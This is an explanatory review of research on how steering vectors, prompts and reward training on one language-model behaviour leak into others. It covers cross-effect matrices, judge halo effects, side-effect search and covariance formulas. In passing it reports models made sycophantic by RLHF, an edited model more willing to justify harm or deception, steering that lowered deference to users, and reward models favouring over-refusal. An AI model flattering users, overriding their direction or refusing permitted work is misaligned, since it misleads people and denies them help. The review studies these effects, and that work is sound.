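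These figures are averages over three models and two kinds of conversation, and the effects vary considerably across both. Telling Llama 3 to be impartial raised nearly every other attribute on task requests and lowered most of them in small talk. GPT-5-mini showed only weak side effects on task requests, while Qwen3-8B showed strong ones in both settings. A team therefore can't use the averaged grid to predict how an instruction to be impartial will affect its own chatbot.

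### What it costs to restore a lost style

Cho and colleagues tested their two repairs on five pairs of styles. One repair names both styles in the prompt, and the other adds a steering vector for the style that weakened. The table gives win rates against the neutral reply. In each cell, the first number is for the style the user originally asked for, and the second is for the style that weakened.

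| Asked for / lost (model) | First word only | Second word only | Both words | Steering vector for the lost style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise / expert (Llama 3) | 81 / 28 | 48 / 71 | 48 / 71 | 37 / 66 |
| Efficient / helpful (Llama 3) | 53 / 29 | 59 / 60 | 39 / 95 | 32 / 94 |
| Curious / empathetic (Llama 3) | 82 / 44 | 73 / 84 | 93 / 88 | 94 / 82 |
| Engaging / impartial (Qwen3) | 98 / 30 | 25 / 79 | 99 / 48 | 95 / 47 |
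| Polite / efficient (Qwen3) | 70 / 44 | 22 / 52 | 98 / 64 | 96 / 46 |

Asking for "concise and expert" produced the same scores on these measures as asking for "expert" alone. With "engaging and impartial", Qwen3 stayed as engaging as before, while its impartiality recovered only to the neutral level. Naming two styles therefore doesn't reliably produce a reply halfway between them. Cho and colleagues found that swapping the order of the words didn't remove the side effects.

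The efficient–helpful pair is the weakest evidence for a trade-off. "Efficient" on its own won only 53% on efficiency, so there was little efficiency to lose, and "helpful" on its own did better, at 59%. Both repairs raised helpfulness to about 95%, compared with 60% for the word "helpful" alone. A possible reason, from the paper's appendix, is that the algorithms for both repairs start the prompt with "You are a helpful assistant", while the neutral prompt has no such phrase.

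The steering results also call for caution. According to the main text, the model received the original style instruction as well as the vector, but the algorithm in the appendix uses a prompt with no style word. If the appendix is right, the last column shows the effect of a vector for expertise alone, so a low score for conciseness is to be expected. The layer for adding the vector was chosen by how well it restored the lost style, with no check on the other style. The test set was also small, with 40 of the 200 messages, or about 20 for the pairs tested only on small talk.

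Cho and colleagues say themselves that the experiment doesn't rule out better methods, such as fine-tuning or repeated prompting.

### Sixty-seven behaviours

Ong and colleagues built a much larger matrix by steering Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B with steering vectors instead of instructions. It covers 67 behaviours from seven areas, including coding, tutoring, emotional support and safety. The behaviours include humour, empathy, strictness in refusing and adding security checks to code.

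Each steering vector came from about 50 contrasting pairs of prompts. A behaviour got a row only if its vector moved its own score in the right direction, and 52, 52 and 47 behaviours passed on the three models. All 67 kept a column, since a behaviour that failed this test may still change when another is steered.

For each vector, they looked for the widest range of strengths, from suppressing the behaviour to strengthening it, at which the text stayed coherent. Text counted as coherent if it didn't become repetitive and its perplexity, a standard measure of how surprising it was to the unsteered model, rose by at most 20%. They picked five strengths within that range and generated four replies at each strength to each of 96 prompts. The prompts came in six sets of 16, chosen to give different behaviours a chance to appear, since refusal, for example, can't be measured on requests that no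 model would refuse. Over 67 behaviours, this comes to about 128,000 replies per model.

A separate model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every reply on every behaviour from 1 to 4. Ong and colleagues averaged the four possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, so a reply with equal chances of a 2 and a 3 scores 2.5. This average detects shifts much smaller than a whole point.

For each prompt they then fitted a straight line through the scores for behaviour j against the strength of steering along behaviour i. The cell is the average slope over the prompts:

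M_ij = average over prompts of the slope of score j on steering strength i

*Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) had already used a fitted slope to measure how well a vector moves its own target, and Ong and colleagues extended it to every pair. Since some vectors tolerate a wider range of strengths than others, they multiply the slope by the width of that range, w_i, to get the total change in score:

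Δ_ij = w_i · M_ij

Steering ranges from suppression to amplification, so Δ is the difference between the two extremes. If the attribute changes linearly with steering strength, the change from an unsteered reply to the most strongly steered one is about half of Δ.

A matrix this large will contain false positives. On Gemma-3-4B there are 3,432 off-diagonal cells to test, and about 170 of them would pass an ordinary 5% significance test even if steering had no side effects. Ong and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which tightens the threshold so that, on average, at most about 5% of the cells declared significant should be false positives. Of the 1,124 cells that passed on that model, about 56 at most should be false positives.

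| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours with a working steering vector | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Off-diagonal cells tested | 3,432 | 3,432 | 3,102 |
| Significant cells | 1,124 (33%) | 1,676 (49%) | 1,562 (50%) |
| Median size of a significant effect (points) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Significant effects above half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |
| Pairs that affect each other in opposite directions | 39 | 95 | 53 |

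Steering one behaviour therefore changed about 22 to 33 others. Most of the changes were modest. A user might not notice a change of a quarter of a point in a single reply, on a scale from 1 to 4 and measured from one extreme of steering to the other. Some changes were much larger. On Gemma-3-4B, the vector for clear policy explanations raised initiative (offering unrequested suggestions) by 1.09 points, and the vector for minimal answers reduced the use of examples by 0.92.

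When Ong and colleagues rebuilt the matrix separately from each half of the prompts, the two versions ranked the cells similarly (rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86). The average effect of one behaviour on another therefore reproduces, but on Gemma-3-4B, how a single effect varied between the six sets of prompts reproduced poorly (a correlation of 0.28). The matrix is therefore of little use for predicting whether steering will do more harm in coding than in customer support.

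### Shared patterns in the matrix

Some behaviours change no matter which one is steered. On the three models, the scored behaviour alone accounts for 34% to 49% of the variation in effect size, compared with 5% to 15% for the steered behaviour alone. A large effect for one pair of behaviours may therefore have little to do with that pairing.

One way to isolate the effect specific to a pair of attributes is to subtract the cell's row and column averages, then add back the average of the whole matrix. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) does this to a 30 × 30 matrix of traits that pass from one model to another through training data. Suppose a cell is 0.6, its row averages 0.3, its column averages 0.5 and the whole matrix averages 0.2. The result is 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0, so a generally disruptive vector and a generally sensitive behaviour account for the whole effect.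 The same study notes that cells sharing a trait aren't independent, which limits what can be concluded from a correlation between two such matrices.

Ong and colleagues found that a single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in each of their matrices. Roughly, each steering vector has one number for how much it makes the model elaborate, each behaviour has one number for how much it depends on elaboration, and their product approximates the vector's effect on that behaviour. In this pattern, initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching increase together while punchiness and minimal answers decrease, or the reverse.

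They also estimated how many patterns of this kind the matrix's thousands of cells contain, using a formula that gives k when k patterns are equally strong and less than k when a few of them dominate. With all the behaviours on the same scale, the estimate was 4.6 to 4.9, compared with 23 to 26 for matrices with the entries shuffled.

Between 43% and 50% of the significant effects are due more to something other than the main pattern, elaboration, and at least 80% keep their direction after that pattern is removed. On the two Gemma models, the effects on safety behaviours mostly fall outside the pattern, so a developer could hold elaboration constant and still change how the model handles a dangerous request. On Qwen, much more of the safety effect follows elaboration.

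The dominant pattern probably depends on what researchers steer. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) made vectors for five traits of a tool-using model, and all five mainly raised autonomy and reduced deference to the user. The vectors for persistence and for calibrating risk moved autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations but their own traits by only 0.52 and 0.40. The vectors still led to different kinds of action. Without steering, 78% of the model's tool calls were questions to the user. With the tool-use vector, 88% were web searches, and with the autonomy vector, 48% ran code.

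### One-way effects and the failure of similarity

Some pairs of behaviours affect each other in opposite directions. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where both effects were significant, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. Ong and colleagues retested these pairs, requiring both effects to pass a stricter test. All 39 pairs passed on Gemma-3-4B, as did 89 of the 90 they could test on Gemma-3-12B and 46 of 53 on Qwen.

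When steering along attribute A raises B but steering along B lowers A, a common safety check can't predict both effects correctly. The check compares steering vectors before anyone uses them, usually by cosine similarity, which is the same for A and B as for B and A. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The check is based on the assumption that if the vector for a cheerful tone is at right angles to the vector for refusal, steering toward cheerfulness shouldn't affect refusals.

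The cosine similarity between two steering vectors is generally a poor predictor of how steering along one affects the other's attribute. Ong and colleagues fitted a line from cosine to effect on some behaviours and used it to predict the effects for the others. Cosine explained at most 19% of the variance, and the best of several refinements explained 23%. Pairs of behaviours whose effects on each other have opposite signs can't be the main reason, since they make up no more than about a quarter of the pairs that affect each other. Similarity to the refusal vector was not a useful warning of changes in refusal either, since its correlation with the measured effect was slightly negative on all three models, and the data rule out a correlation above about +0.19.

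Steering vectors are poor predictors even of their own effects. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) examined 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between how far a vector separates positive from negative examples and how well it steers.

*PERSONA* (2026) appears to disagree, concluding from one pair of attributes that steering stays on target. It steered a model along "nervous" and measured the effect on "careless", whose vector correlates with that of "nervous" at 0.60. Carelessness changed less than nervousness, but a smaller effect can still matter. The typical side effect in Ong and colleagues' matrices is also smaller than a deliberate change, and each matrix contains more than a thousand side effects.

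### Forecasting a side effect

Measuring a full matrix takes about 128,000 steered replies, so Ong and colleagues also tried to predict the cells from ordinary text. They collected between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered replies per model and fitted two things to them. One is a probe for each behaviour, r_j, a set of weights that predicts the judge's score from the activations at a late layer of the network. The other is a linear map, W, that predicts the activations at that late layer from those at the earlier layer where the steering vector goes in. The forecast carries the steering vector v_i through the map and compares the result with the probe:

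forecast_ij = (W v_i) · r_j

A positive number means the affected behaviour should increase. The forecast uses a vector for the steered behaviour and a probe for the affected one, so the forecast for A's effect on B can differ in sign from the forecast for B's effect on A.

The forecasting method was tested on behaviours whose measured effects had been held back. Among the tenth of cells with the largest forecasts, it predicted the direction of the effect correctly 68%, 78% and 71% of the time on the three models. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50% to 58% of the time, and plain cosine similarity was right 66%, 75% and 67% of the time on the cells it flagged. On the cells both methods could score, the forecast led by one to four points, which is not distinguishable from zero.

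Unlike cosine, the forecast covers behaviours for which no working vector exists. It also ranks a vector's side effects better. Its average rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.27 to 0.39, against 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine, while noise in the measurements limits any method to between 0.79 and 0.91. These figures leave out the behaviours that the probes couldn't recognise. With all 67 behaviours included, the forecast's correlation falls to between 0.16 and 0.30.

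The forecast is worse at finding the large effects. The top tenth of forecasts included only about a fifth of the cells with the largest measured effects. Choosing the behaviours that had changed most under other vectors was a better way to identify the five most at risk from a new vector. It was right for 42% to 54% of the picks, compared with 25% to 34% for the forecast.

Somebody who expects to steer the same model many times would probably do best to measure the matrix once. For each new vector, they could then copy the row of the most similar vector already in the matrix. Cosine similarity poorly predicts whether A will change B, but it is quite good at finding a vector that has similar effects to A. Copying rows this way gave rank correlations of 0.47 to 0.52, higher than the forecast on all three models.

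### Does the judge create the pattern?

Both matrices depend on an LLM judge, and any judge's opinion of one quality can affect its rating of another. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces this halo effect to work by the psychologist Edward Thorndike in 1920 and describes a test for it in language models. The model rates one attribute of something, then rates it again with a prompt that also describes an unrelated attribute as good or bad. The model shows a halo effect if its rating rises after the good description or falls after the bad one.

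A halo effect in the judge could add false effects to a cross-effect matrix. If steering makes replies warmer and the judge is biased toward warm replies, it may also score them higher on expertise, clarity and honesty. The cells for those attributes would then appear to show leakage, even though only warmth changed.

A language model judge's rating of one attribute is especially likely to influence its rating of another when it rates both in the same prompt. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) had GPT-4 rate summaries on four attributes in a single prompt. For one pair of attributes, its scores correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human scores. Changing the order in which a model rated the attributes also changed the ratings. Cho et al. and Ong et al. both used a separate prompt for each attribute, so earlier ratings could not influence later ones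 in this way.

Some halo remains under better conditions, and replacing the judge with people wouldn't remove it from a steering study, because people show halo too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured how strongly twelve judges' marks for different qualities of an essay were still correlated after allowing for the essay's overall standard. The average correlation was 0.264, with a range from 0.15 to 0.49. When the same analysis was applied to two trained human markers rating the same qualities, no judge had more halo than the human with more halo on either set of essays. On one set, the median judge was at 0.19 and the humans were at 0.36 and 0.47.

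Ong and colleagues ran several checks, some more informative than others. In one, they added a random direction to the activations at 7.5 times the usual strength, and scores moved by about 0.007 points. Disturbing the model therefore doesn't shift scores by itself. But a random direction probably doesn't make replies warmer or better, so it wouldn't trigger a halo effect even if the scoring were prone to one. This check also covered only six cells.

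A second judge from a different model family, Qwen-3.6-27B, rescored about 35,000 ratings, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.93 with those of the first judge, a Gemma model. The results are therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of the Gemma judge, but the agreement doesn't rule out a halo effect shared by both judges, in which a text's score on one attribute influences its scores on others.

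The unsteered replies are a better test of whether the judge has a halo effect, a tendency to mark the 67 behaviours up or down together, because it would appear on ordinary text as well. On unsteered replies, the strongest common pattern accounted for only 9% to 10% of the variance, compared with about 64% in the matrices. Pairs of behaviours that exclude each other by definition were also no more common among the significant cells than in the matrix as a whole. However, the judge might still have a halo effect on steered replies, because steering pushes them to extremes that ordinary text seldom reaches.

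Length is the most likely source of a halo, since judges tend to give long answers higher marks. The change a vector made to the length of replies correlated at 0.93 or 0.94 with its place on the main pattern. Ong and colleagues estimated how the judge's marks vary with length on unsteered text, removed that part from every score and rebuilt the matrices. The main pattern didn't shrink, and its share rose from 56–65% to 71–76%. A simple model in which steering acts only through length explained 11% to 19% of the effects. Longer replies under steering seem to contain more of what the judge gives marks for, such as examples and next steps.

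The comparison with human ratings is the weakest part of the case. One of the paper's authors rated 15 of the most prominent behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, starting from ratings drafted by a language model. Four behaviours met the target of a rank correlation of at least 0.70 with the judge: harmful-intent detection, empathy, simplicity for novices and the use of analogies. Initiative and the use of examples, which appear in most of the strongest effects on Gemma-3-4B, did not. Only one of the nine strongest effects that the paper lists for that model involves two behaviours that met the target. In that case, steering towards analogies made explanations simpler for beginners, which is easy to believe.

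Cho and colleagues had fewer safeguards. They randomised the order of the two replies, which removes position bias, and compared replies from the same model, which removes any preference for one model's writing. But they used a single judge of 8 billion parameters and had no human ratings, so the odd results, such as empathy raising impartiality, could easily be halo effects, in which the judge's impression of one attribute affects its rating of another. Halo effects may also explain part of the drop in expertise when replies were steered to be concise.

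Halo can't affect measures that don't use a judge, such as the formulas for reading difficulty and formality that Chang and colleagues used, or a count of tool calls. Both kinds of measure showed substantial leakage, so halo can't explain all of it, though it may well inflate the cells for vaguer qualities such as expertise.

### Side effects that nobody listed

A cross-effect matrix shows changes only in the attributes that somebody thought to include. If steering makes a model repeatedly mention Albania, the matrix won't show it unless one of the columns measures that.

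Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, built an automated search that starts from the models' replies. It gives the same prompts, grouped by topic, to a model before and after some change. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of replies and describes how the two models differ. Another language model then reads that description and a new reply, without being told which model wrote the reply, and scores from 0 to 100 which of the two models the reply fits better. The search keeps the description only if these scores separate the two models better than chance, after a correction for the number of descriptions tested.

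This design deals with the halo problem by asking the judge which model wrote a reply, a question with a known answer. In a matrix, nobody knows the true expertise of a reply, so a biased score looks like any other. With this design, a judge who merely likes one model's replies won't answer more accurately unless the description helps to tell the models' replies apart.

Pope and colleagues first tried the search on changes they had planted. They secretly instructed a copy of a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to adopt one of 36 personas, then ran the search four times for each persona using only prompts about other topics. Every run produced at least one description that named the planted persona. Nearly all the descriptions passed the test (34.6 out of 35 on average), but only 65% of the topics yielded one that matched the persona. The rest yielded descriptions of a related but vaguer trait.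 A description that passes is therefore useful for telling two models apart, but it may not accurately describe what changed.

They then examined three real changes to models. Each involved training or editing a model's parameters for a purpose other than style, but the search works the same way on any pair of models. The table gives the average number of descriptions that passed on each collection of prompts over three runs.

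| Change to the model | Personality and values (135 tried) | Open-ended completions about people and groups (50 tried) | Common misconceptions (15 tried) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10.0 | 0.7 |

Pope and colleagues changed ten facts in Llama 3 8B with a method meant to affect only those facts. The edited model drifted towards politics in Belarus, Albania and the USSR, and in one group of prompts it turned entertainers into political figures. One of the edits involved Tirana, the capital of Albania, which probably explains some of this. The edited model was also more willing to justify harm or deception. A standard personality test, which measures only whether the model leans towards "Yes" or "No", showed almost no change.

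In the unlearning test, whether the search found a change depended on the prompts. Pope and colleagues' search found no difference between the original model and the one with knowledge of Harry Potter removed when the prompts were questions about personality and values. When the prompts asked for a text about a person or group to be completed, the altered model more often left blanks, gave vague answers or got facts wrong. The effect was mild. The description that best separated the two models had an area under the ROC curve of 0.644, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

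The search costs about $0.09 per description, so running all 200 for one change would cost around $18. It covers only typical replies and can miss rare failures. Its descriptions also tend to combine several differences in one sentence, because each extra clue helps to tell the models apart. This makes it hard to say which difference matters.

Other methods look for changes inside the model, and they tend to find different things. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared a search like this one with a method based on a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into many separate features. The comparisons used models that researchers had fine-tuned to have a known fault. In one comparison, both methods found real differences, but these were side effects of the fine-tuning rather than the fault itself. Only the language-model search detected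 that the fine-tuned model wrote much shorter answers, which is one of the most basic forms of leakage.

Methods that look only at replies can't find a change that never appears in the sampled text. *Diff Mining* (2026) partly avoids this problem by comparing the scores that the two models give to every possible next word and listing the words whose scores changed most often. A tendency can show up in this list before it affects any reply, even on text unrelated to the training. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) looks for features that exist in only one of the two models and presents them as leads that need checking by other means.

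The results of a search for side effects are difficult to check, because checking requires a list of the true side effects, and a search is useful when there isn't one. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) predicts the side effects of fine-tuning from changes in a model's internal features, then compares its predictions with the subjects in a general knowledge test where the fine-tuned model got worse. The paper acknowledges that such a test doesn't measure new toxicity or deception, so it looks for those separately, using another language model to decide which features correspond to harmful behaviour.

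## How correlated rewards produce leakage

A cross-effect matrix measures leakage after steering, but developers who steer by training on rewards can predict much of it beforehand. Among the replies a model already gives to a prompt, those with a high reward tend to differ from the rest in other ways. They may be longer, more formal, or more often correct. Training makes the high-reward replies more common, so their other attributes become more common as well.

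### Deriving the rate

With several rewards r₁, r₂, … and preference weights w₁, w₂, …, the exact solution of KL-penalised training becomes

π_w(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp((w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + …)/β) / Z_w(x)

Let a_j(x, y) be the score of reply y to prompt x on attribute j, and let A_j be its average over the trained model's replies to x. We want to know how fast A_j changes when a developer raises one weight, w_i, and keeps the others fixed.

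Take the logarithm of the solution. Only two of its terms contain w_i. One is the reward term, whose derivative is r_i/β. The other is −log Z_w. Since Z_w is the sum of π₀ · exp(…) over all replies, differentiating log Z_w gives R_i/β, where R_i is the average of r_i over the trained model's replies. So

d log π_w(y|x) / dw_i = (r_i(x, y) − R_i) / β

A reply gains probability if it scores above the model's current average on reward i, and loses probability if it scores below.

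Now, A_j is the sum of π_w · a_j over all replies, and the derivative of a probability is the probability times the derivative of its logarithm. Therefore

dA_j / dw_i = Σ π_w(y|x) · a_j(x, y) · (r_i(x, y) − R_i) / β

The differences r_i − R_i average to zero, so subtracting the constant A_j from a_j leaves the sum unchanged. The result is the definition of a covariance:

dA_j / dw_i = Cov(a_j, r_i) / β

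The covariance is over replies to the same prompt, sampled from the model at its current weights. For a set of prompts, the rate is the average of the per-prompt covariances.

Suppose the reference model gives a detailed answer 20% of the time, and the reward model scores detailed answers one point higher than others. If p is the share of detailed answers, the covariance between "is detailed" and the reward is p(1 − p), which starts at 0.16. Dividing by β = 0.25 gives the rate at which the share initially rises, 0.64 per unit of weight. This rate reaches 1 when half the answers are detailed and falls to about 0.25 at a weight of 1, when 93% are detailed. A factual error that occurs in every detailed answer and in no others has the same covariance with the reward, so it spreads at the same rate.

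Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the total change for a push of any strength. In the notation used here, for a single reward r, it is

change in the average of a = Cov₀(a, e^(r/β)) / (average of e^(r/β) under the reference model)

where Cov₀ is the covariance under the reference model. Everything on the right can be estimated before any training takes place. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove the same formula and turn it into an estimator. The developer samples replies from the untrained model, scores each one on the reward and on the other attribute, and averages the attribute with weights proportional to e^(r/β). In their tests, the estimate of the gain in the reward itself typically settled with fewer than a thousand samples per prompt, though it needed more when β was small,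 because a few high-reward replies then carry most of the weight.

Best-of-N sampling follows a similar rule. Shapira and colleagues show that it changes the average of attribute a by N · Cov₀(a, U^(N−1)), where U is the share of the reference model's replies that score no higher than the given reply. This change depends only on the ranking of the replies, so exaggerating a small difference in their scores doesn't make it larger.

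### What the formula implies

The rate of leakage is zero only when the covariance is zero, and a covariance that starts at zero may change during training. Suppose a model's most accurate replies are mildly funny, and its driest and most joke-filled replies both contain more mistakes. Humour and accuracy could then be uncorrelated at first. But once training makes the typical reply more than mildly funny, the covariance becomes negative and accuracy falls. Leakage can also average to zero over a set of prompts while the model gets better on some and worse on others.

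The penalty β divides every covariance equally, so for small pushes a stronger penalty reduces the leakage and the intended gain in the same proportion.

If each attribute is itself one of the rewards, the matrix of rates is symmetric, because Cov(r_i, r_j) equals Cov(r_j, r_i). If extra weight on humour lowers helpfulness, extra weight on helpfulness must lower humour at the same rate. Ong and colleagues' matrices for steering vectors are not symmetric. This doesn't contradict the formula, which applies to reweighting a model's replies by a score, not to adding a vector to its activations.

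Even with rewards, the symmetry holds only for small pushes from the same starting model. A strong push along humour favours the funniest replies, which can be quite different from the most helpful replies favoured by a strong push along helpfulness. The effect of the humour push on helpfulness can then differ in size, and even in sign, from the effect of the helpfulness push on humour.

### Working it with published ratings

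NVIDIA's two HelpSteer datasets contain human ratings of the same replies on several attributes. Wang and colleagues report how strongly each attribute correlates with helpfulness in the first dataset, and *HelpSteer2* does so for the second. If a developer trains for helpfulness, an attribute whose correlation with helpfulness is ρ rises by ρ standard deviations for each standard deviation that helpfulness rises, at least while the change is small. In the first dataset, verbosity correlates with helpfulness at 0.26, so each extra point of helpfulness adds about 0.24 points of verbosity, both on scales from 0 to 4. In HelpSteer2, the correlation is 0.06 and the corresponding increase is about 0.04 points.

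A developer might want to raise helpfulness and hold a second attribute still. The natural way is to subtract a multiple λ of the second reward, so that the model trains on r₁ − λr₂. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses a reward of this form, with a cost in place of r₂. The second attribute now changes at the rate

(Cov(r₁, r₂) − λ · Var(r₂)) / β

which is zero when λ = Cov(r₁, r₂)/Var(r₂). With that λ, the first reward rises at the rate

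(Var(r₁) − Cov(r₁, r₂)²/Var(r₂)) / β = (1 − ρ²) · Var(r₁)/β

Without the correction, the mean of r₁ would have risen at a rate of Var(r₁)/β, so holding the second attribute fixed preserves a fraction 1 − ρ² of the gain. The table gives this fraction for the published correlations.

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Same, HelpSteer2 | Gain left if held fixed, HelpSteer | Same, HelpSteer2 |
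|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 27% | 11% |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 60% | 75% |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 94% | 97% |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 93% | over 99% |

Holding verbosity fixed therefore sacrifices little of the gain in helpfulness, while holding correctness fixed would remove almost nine-tenths of it. Few people would want more helpful replies that are no more correct, but the same arithmetic applies to any pair of attributes with a correlation of 0.94.

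The 11% compares the two rewards at the same weight, which slightly overstates the loss, because the corrected reward also moves the model less. If the developer raises the weight until the KL divergence from the reference is as large as before, the share left is the square root of 11%, or about a third. Getting the whole gain back would take nine times the weight and nine times the divergence. (All of this assumes that the push stays small.)

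For an attribute that a reply either has or lacks, Shapira and colleagues derive the exact penalty that stops it from becoming more common, however strong the push. The penalty is β log(A/B), where A is the average of e^(r/β) over the reference model's replies that have the attribute, and B is the same average over those that don't. In the example of the detailed answers, the penalty is exactly one point, which is their whole lead. Detailed answers return to 20% and the whole gain is lost, consistent with the formula for a correlation of 1.

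### Why a dataset's correlation is only a guide

The formula uses the covariance among replies to a single prompt. Published correlations usually pool replies to thousands of prompts, so they also include differences between prompts. Those differences don't affect training because the reply probabilities must sum to one for each prompt. For both datasets, *HelpSteer2* reports a correlation between helpfulness and prompt length, which could only come from pooling because all replies to a prompt share the same prompt length.

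Pooling ratings across prompts can even reverse the sign of the correlation between verbosity and helpfulness. Suppose a quick factual question gets two replies, one rated 1 for verbosity and 3 for helpfulness, the other rated 2 for both. A request for an essay also gets two replies, one rated 3 for verbosity and 4 for helpfulness, the other rated 4 for verbosity and 3 for helpfulness. Over all four replies the correlation is +0.32, so longer replies seem better. Within each prompt, though, the shorter reply is more helpful, and training on these ratings would make replies shorter. HelpSteer has four replies to each prompt and HelpSteer2 has two, so anyone with the data can compute the within-prompt correlation. The pooled correlation could be too high or too low.

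Real training also falls short of the exact solution. Monteiro Paes and colleagues computed the highest reward any method could reach for a given KL divergence, on a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model and a safety task with a 7-billion-parameter model. Best-of-N sampling came close to this limit throughout. The reinforcement-learning algorithms PPO and GRPO stayed well below it, even after an extensive search over settings.

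PPO and GRPO gained less reward for the same divergence, so some of the changes they made to the model were ones the reward doesn't favour. Some of those changes may be leakage that covariance with the reward would not predict, so the smaller gain in reward doesn't show that real training leaks less.

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory directly on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They took factual questions and added a mistaken suggestion from the user. For each question, a model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them all. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then ran best-of-N sampling with another model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on these questions and fell on the others.

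This supports the formula's prediction about the direction of leakage, even when the covariance comes from a different model than the one being steered, but it doesn't test the predicted size. It is also an easy test, because best-of-N is the method that follows the theory most closely. For PPO, the only reported result is that a trained model was more sycophantic than the model it started from.

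### Where the correlations come from

Some correlations reflect a real connection. An answer with the wrong dose or date usually isn't much help, so helpfulness and correctness would be correlated however carefully people rated them. Wang and colleagues found that their four other attributes jointly account for 73% of the variance in helpfulness. A developer can't remove such a correlation by cleaning the data, and usually wouldn't want to.

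Other correlations come from the raters. In both HelpSteer datasets, annotators rated all five attributes of a reply, so their impression of one attribute could influence their ratings of the others (a halo effect). The HelpSteer2 ratings suggest that this happened. Two annotators rating the same reply agreed on its helpfulness at 0.79 and on its correctness at 0.79 (weighted Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance), yet the dataset's helpfulness and correctness scores correlate at 0.94. The comparison is loose, because the dataset keeps three annotators' ratings of each reply, and combining them would remove some noise. Still, one would expect this pattern if annotators formed a single impression of a reply and used it for both ratings. One remedy is to have different people label each attribute.

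Raters can also favour an attribute that nobody asked them to judge. Shapira and colleagues trace sycophancy to comparisons between a reply that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. They show that a Bradley–Terry reward model that fits the raters' choices perfectly scores agreement higher on average exactly when the average log-odds of raters choosing the agreeing reply is positive. This average can be negative even when raters usually choose the agreeing reply. For example, if they pick it 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 1% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing would be absurd, the average log-odds is slightly negative and the reward favours correction on average.

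They also conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, since that person will tend to reward agreement with their own mistakes.

The third source is the choice of replies to rate. The correlation between coherence and helpfulness fell from 0.63 in HelpSteer to 0.50 in HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 attributes the drop to stronger models, which wrote coherent replies nearly every time (an average rating of 3.64 out of 4). Because coherence hardly varied, it couldn't explain much of the variation in helpfulness.

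HelpSteer2 interprets the fall in verbosity's correlation with helpfulness, from 0.26 in HelpSteer to 0.06, as a sign that annotators had become less influenced by long answers. That may be right, but the replies and prompts also changed. HelpSteer's replies came from a single model with 43 billion parameters. HelpSteer2's came from models of several sizes and generations, with a few from people, and the team deliberately varied the style of some of them. The prompts shifted from business tasks with long reference texts to ordinary chat. Any of these changes could have lowered the correlation even if the raters' preferences had stayed the same.

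The same reward can cause severe leakage in one model and hardly any in another, because leakage depends on the replies the model gives during training, which may differ from those in both datasets. If a model almost never gives in to a user's false claim, its replies contain almost no variation in sycophancy for a reward to act on. Shapira and colleagues point out that sycophancy then barely grows, whichever replies the reward model scores higher.

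### Helpfulness and harmlessness in reward models

Helpfulness and harmlessness are the best-known pair of conflicting rewards. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the study behind Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, describes a model that was over-optimised for harmlessness and probably still under-optimised for helpfulness.

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, looked for the conflict in the reward models themselves. They trained one reward model on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, one on the harmlessness part, and one on both. They did this for three sizes of GPT-2 and three of SmolLM2, with three random seeds, making 54 reward models. They then measured how often each model scored the right reply highest on 25 public tests. XSTest, for example, checks that a model refuses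 unsafe requests and answers safe ones that look unsafe. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and each of the last two rows is a plain average over its tests.

| Test | Helpful only | Harmless only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse dangerous requests (RewardBench) | 0.2 | 95.8 | 41.6 |
| XSTest, should refuse | 11.5 | 98.7 | 86.1 |
| XSTest, should answer | 91.4 | 5.8 | 63.9 |
| Eight harmlessness tests | 31 | 71 | 61 |
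| Seventeen helpfulness tests | 51 | 44 | 50 |

The 0.2% in the first row is far below the 50% that guessing would give. On those prompts, the helpful-only reward was almost always higher for the reply that complied than for the refusal. Among replies like these, helpfulness reward and refusal have a strong negative covariance, so training on that reward alone should reduce refusals. Because the pairs come from a benchmark, they are better evidence of the direction of the leakage in a language model than of its size.

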